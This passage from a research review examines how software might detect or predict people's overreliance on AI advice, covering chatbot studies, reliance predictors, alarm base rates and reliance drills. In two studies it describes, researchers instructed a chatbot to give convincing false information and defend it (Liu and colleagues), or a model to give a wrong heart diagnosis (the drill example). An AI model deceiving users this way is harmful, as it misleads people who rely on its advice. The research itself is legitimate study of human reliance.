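Many single decisions are reversible too. A doctor can correct a prescription before the pharmacy fills it, and a programmer can undo a change. Software that asks users to confirm their answers can detect a switch before it takes effect. B switched 34 times, 9 of them to wrong advice. If the software asked for a second look after every switch, it would cover 9 of the 14 cases in which B accepted wrong advice. For A, it would cover only 1 of 11, because A had already made the other 10 mistakes before seeing the advice.

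The argument also combines three delays with different remedies. Researchers may be waiting for the user's input, for the true answer or for the end of a recording. The Offloading Score needs no questionnaire, but Padmakumar and colleagues computed it on finished recordings. Asking users for a rating after every case gets the rating sooner, but does not show whether the advice was right.

### What software can know before the final answer

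In a two-step protocol, the software knows the user's first answer before it shows the advice. The risk that the user will accept wrong advice depends on whether that answer matches the AI's, but not in the same way for every user. B accepted wrong advice in 9 of 50 cases where the first answer differed from the AI's (18%) and in 5 of 50 where it matched (10%). For A, the figures were 1 of 20 (5%) and 10 of 80 (12.5%). A system that warned users only when they disagreed with the AI would cover most of B's mistakes but miss nearly all of A's.

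The software can also ask how confident the user is. Zheng and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that people who are confident in their first answer rely more on themselves, particularly when that answer is right. Low confidence may therefore suggest that a user is about to follow the advice, but it does not show whether the advice is correct.

Past behaviour can be measured without asking developers extra questions. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions were associated with higher past acceptance counts and rates for both the developer and the project. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a deployed system that uses a developer's behaviour to decide whether to show a suggestion. The system is meant to save computing power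 and match what developers want. It does not address overreliance, because hiding suggestions that a developer would have rejected does nothing about the faulty ones that the developer accepts.

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) lists two other signals researchers have used: how quickly a user accepts a suggestion and how much of the time they spend looking at it. Acceptance speed can be measured only after the user accepts, while an eye tracker can record gaze before then.

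*A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines* (2018) uses two physiological signals, brain activity and the skin's electrical response, which researchers can record and process while someone works. It rejects the common technique of measuring the brain's response to a specific event, because such events are hard to identify in a real interaction. Even an accurate sensor of this kind would estimate trust rather than reliance.

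### Behaviour linked to overreliance

Liu and colleagues looked for warning signs in the way people use a chatbot. They gave 77 participants from two universities three tasks, with 15 minutes for each, and a chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible false information and to defend it if challenged.

| Task | Planted misinformation | Overreliance score |
|---|---|---|
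| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert | a wrong ranking with convincing reasons | how much worse the ranking was with the chatbot than without it |
| Summarise a 700-word scientific article | 11 altered facts | share of the errors that remained in the summary |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 errors, such as wrong admission prices | share of the errors that remained in the plan |

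A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers divided the recordings into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used a machine-learning model to group windows with similar sequences of actions, which produced 154 groups. They kept the 54 groups whose overreliance scores were similar in the training and test data, and 18 of these had significantly high or low scores. They then compared the recordings with participants' own accounts of their strategies and described five patterns.

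| Behaviour | Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | trip | 5 or 6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | 1 to 3 times a minute, sometimes followed by edits |
| Reading the task first | summary and trip | did not show this pattern | scrolled through the task page at the start |
| Consulting the chatbot | survival ranking | returned to the chatbot for each item | read its response, then ranked the items alone |
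| Finding and editing text | summary | scrolled quickly, then copied or pasted a long passage | made small edits in specific places |
| Pausing before a prompt | survival ranking | hesitated, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | did not show this pattern |

Some of these signs appear early. Careful reading typically showed up about 16 or 17 seconds into a task, which would leave software most of the session to help. Liu and colleagues suggest, for instance, that it could highlight names and numbers in pasted text and look for sources that support them.

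However, the experiment only found correlates of overreliance and did not test a live detector. Liu and colleagues acknowledge they have too little data to build a predictive model, and warn that time pressure, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same behaviour.

Every window also received the participant's score for the whole task. If a participant checked the chatbot carefully for a minute but copied everything else, the careful minute still received a high overreliance score. A 15-minute session produces nearly 900 overlapping ten-second windows from one person, all with the same score, so the data contain far less independent evidence than the same number of separate observations would.

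The planted errors affect what the patterns mean. A participant who pasted whole paragraphs into the travel plan would almost automatically have pasted the errors too. The same behaviour would have done no harm if the chatbot had been accurate. Recordings can show that a user is not checking the advice, but software needs other information to detect wrong advice.

The hesitation pattern is the least certain to hold elsewhere. It is based on only nine participants, and the chatbot was instructed to defend its mistakes. One participant reported that the chatbot "convinced me" after they discussed their disagreement. If a chatbot corrects itself when challenged, the same questions could protect users from its mistakes.

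### Predicting a choice before the user makes it

Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, tested a live predictor. Participants had to identify distorted characters in 60 images, and chose for each image whether to do it themselves or leave it to an AI that was right about half the time. The system selected when to show them how confident the AI was.

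For each image, a model predicted how likely the participant was to choose the AI if the confidence figure was shown and if it was hidden. The system compared both predictions with the AI's estimated chance of success. If that chance was 30%, and the participant would choose the AI 70% of the time without the figure and 40% with it, showing the figure would reduce the gap from 40 percentage points to 10. The system showed the figure only when the predicted reduction in the gap was large enough.

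Fukuchi and Yamada trained the model on choices by 151 people. At its best point in training, it predicted 81.6% of choices correctly. They then used it with 52 new participants. When software showed the confidence figure at random, people chose less well if they saw it less often. With the predictive system, showing it less often made little difference. The evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two versions. The random-display results came from the group that had supplied the training data.

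A more recent attempt had less success. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025, revised 2026), Nargund, Caetano and colleagues asked 21 chess players to play a game with an AI partner. On each turn, one of them chose the type of piece and the other chose the move, and the player decided who did which. The researchers recorded the players' gaze and trained a model to predict when the players would change roles. To imitate live use, they gave the model only the information available up to each second of a turn.

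About 50% of the changes the model predicted were real, and it found 56% of all changes. Changes made up 39% of the data, so random predictions of a change would have been right 39% of the time. The model's average precision across all alarm thresholds was about 0.56, compared with 0.39 for random predictions.

Most of this performance came from the position on the chessboard. A model that used only the position scored 0.51, while one that used only gaze and timing scored 0.42, close to chance. These results do not support Nargund and colleagues' claim that gaze contributed strongly. Players' gaze was more scattered before they changed roles, but only by about a sixth of a standard deviation. A change of role also does not show that a player relied more or less on the AI, since the AI makes part of the decision in either role.

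*RelianceScope* (2026) used language models to classify 150 exchanges between students and a chatbot. The best versions scored an F1 of 0.81 at detecting passive requests for help and 0.76 at detecting passive use of the replies. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases found, and a perfect score is 1. The paper calls these results promising for real-time support. But each exchange included the student's next message and code edits, so the method classifies an exchange too late to change it, though it can still help with the next one.

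| Work | What it predicts or detects | When the data are available | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukuchi and Yamada | whether a person will leave an image to the AI | before the choice | recorded choices, then live use | 81.6% of recorded choices predicted |
| Nargund and colleagues | whether a player will change roles | before the choice | recorded games | 50% of alarms right, 56% of changes found |
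| *RelianceScope* | whether a student is passive | after the student's next actions | recorded exchanges | F1 of 0.81 and 0.76 |

### How many alarms would be right?

None of these three systems predicts whether someone will accept wrong advice. To see how useful such a prediction might be, suppose a detector raises an alarm in 70% of the cases where a user is about to accept wrong advice (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 80% of all other cases (its specificity).

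User B accepted wrong advice in 14 of 100 cases. The detector would raise about 27 alarms, of which about 10 would be correct (0.7 × 14 = 9.8) and 17 false (0.2 × 86 = 17.2). It would miss about 4 of the 14 mistakes.

Most alarms are false because B accepts wrong advice in only a small share of cases. For someone who accepted wrong advice in 2 of 100 cases, the same detector would raise 21 alarms, only one or two of them correct. The detector also performs better than the chess model. With that model's error rates, B would receive about 38 alarms, 8 of them correct.

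B should not reverse an answer just because it triggered an alarm. If false alarms are spread evenly over the other cases, reversing every such answer would correct about 12 mistakes but make 15 right answers wrong, lowering B's accuracy from 76% to about 73%. An alarm is useful only if it leads B to check the case and B can then recognise the right answer.

If a decision is reversible, the software can wait until B has chosen an answer. The table compares this approach with simpler rules that need no detector. The comparison assumes that the detector's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

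| When the software asks B to check | Alarms | Correct alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alarm before B answers | 27 | 10 | 36% |
| B has chosen the AI's answer and the detector raises an alarm | 24 | 10 | 41% |
| B has switched to the AI's answer | 34 | 9 | 26% |
| B has chosen the AI's answer | 84 | 14 | 17% |

Waiting until B has answered removes some false alarms, because B can no longer accept wrong advice after rejecting it. Asking for a check after every switch catches almost as many mistakes as the detector, but raises 7 more alarms than the detector does before B answers. A designer should therefore compare any detector with this rule before collecting gaze data or keystrokes.

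### Why predictors still need retrospective measures

To train a detector, researchers need examples in which they already know whether the user relied on the AI. They label these examples using measures taken after the decision. Fukuchi and Yamada used people's past choices, and Liu and colleagues used scores from finished tasks. A detector can produce its result earlier than the measure it was trained on, but it will reproduce that measure's faults.

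| Label used for training | What would go wrong with A and B |
|---|---|
| Agreement | 80 of A's cases would count as reliance because A already had the AI's answer |
| Switching | the detector would learn nothing about advice that confirms a first answer |
| Self-rating | A would count as more reliant than B, with no indication of which cases involved reliance |
| Accepting wrong advice | 10 of A's 11 examples would be mistakes that A had made before seeing the advice |

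A successful alarm can also look false in the final record. If B checks a case after an alarm and rejects the wrong advice, the record shows no overreliance. A detector that learned from such records would gradually stop raising the alarms that worked.

Where a mistake would do little harm, designers can avoid this by withholding a small random share of alarms and comparing what users do with and without them. Fukuchi and Yamada's training data came from software that showed the confidence figure at random, so their model could learn how people chose with and without it.

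### Testing users with planted mistakes

Labels that depend on the true answer can take a long time to arrive, but organisations can shorten the wait by planting mistakes in an AI system's advice. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose that an investigator secretly make the advice worse and observe whether the user notices. They compare these drills to the fake scam emails companies send to test employees.

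In their medical example, they asked GPT-4o mini which heart disorder went with a particular sound, and secretly instructed it to give a false answer with a convincing explanation. It named aortic stenosis, although the correct answer was atrial septal defect. A medical student who accepted this answer in a drill would fail, and the investigator could step in before the mistake affected a patient.

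A drill is a planned test between ordinary decisions. It measures reliance after the user has responded, but the organisation can use the result to help them before the AI makes a real mistake. Hunter and colleagues recommend starting with a warning and moving to a training course if the user keeps missing mistakes. If many employees fail, the organisation may need to change how it uses the AI or stop using it.

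The planted mistake must be serious enough to matter but not obvious. An unannounced drill during normal work gives the most realistic result but can be unsafe, so Hunter and colleagues would avoid running one during medical emergencies and never run one in live nuclear command and control. They warn that drills could make employees anxious, lead them to reject good advice or push them towards AI tools that nobody monitors. Their paper proposes drills and gives hypothetical examples, so it does not show that drills improve later decisions.

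A single drill is also weak evidence about one person. B accepts 70% of wrong advice, so B would pass about three drills in ten if the planted mistakes were as hard to spot as the AI's own.

Failing a drill does not prove overreliance either. Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following advice on a problem that the user would solve better alone. By this definition, only 1 of A's 11 errors after wrong advice was overreliance, since A would have made the others without the advice. Investigators can identify overreliance by asking for an answer before showing the advice in the drill, or by using problems like those the user has already solved without AI.
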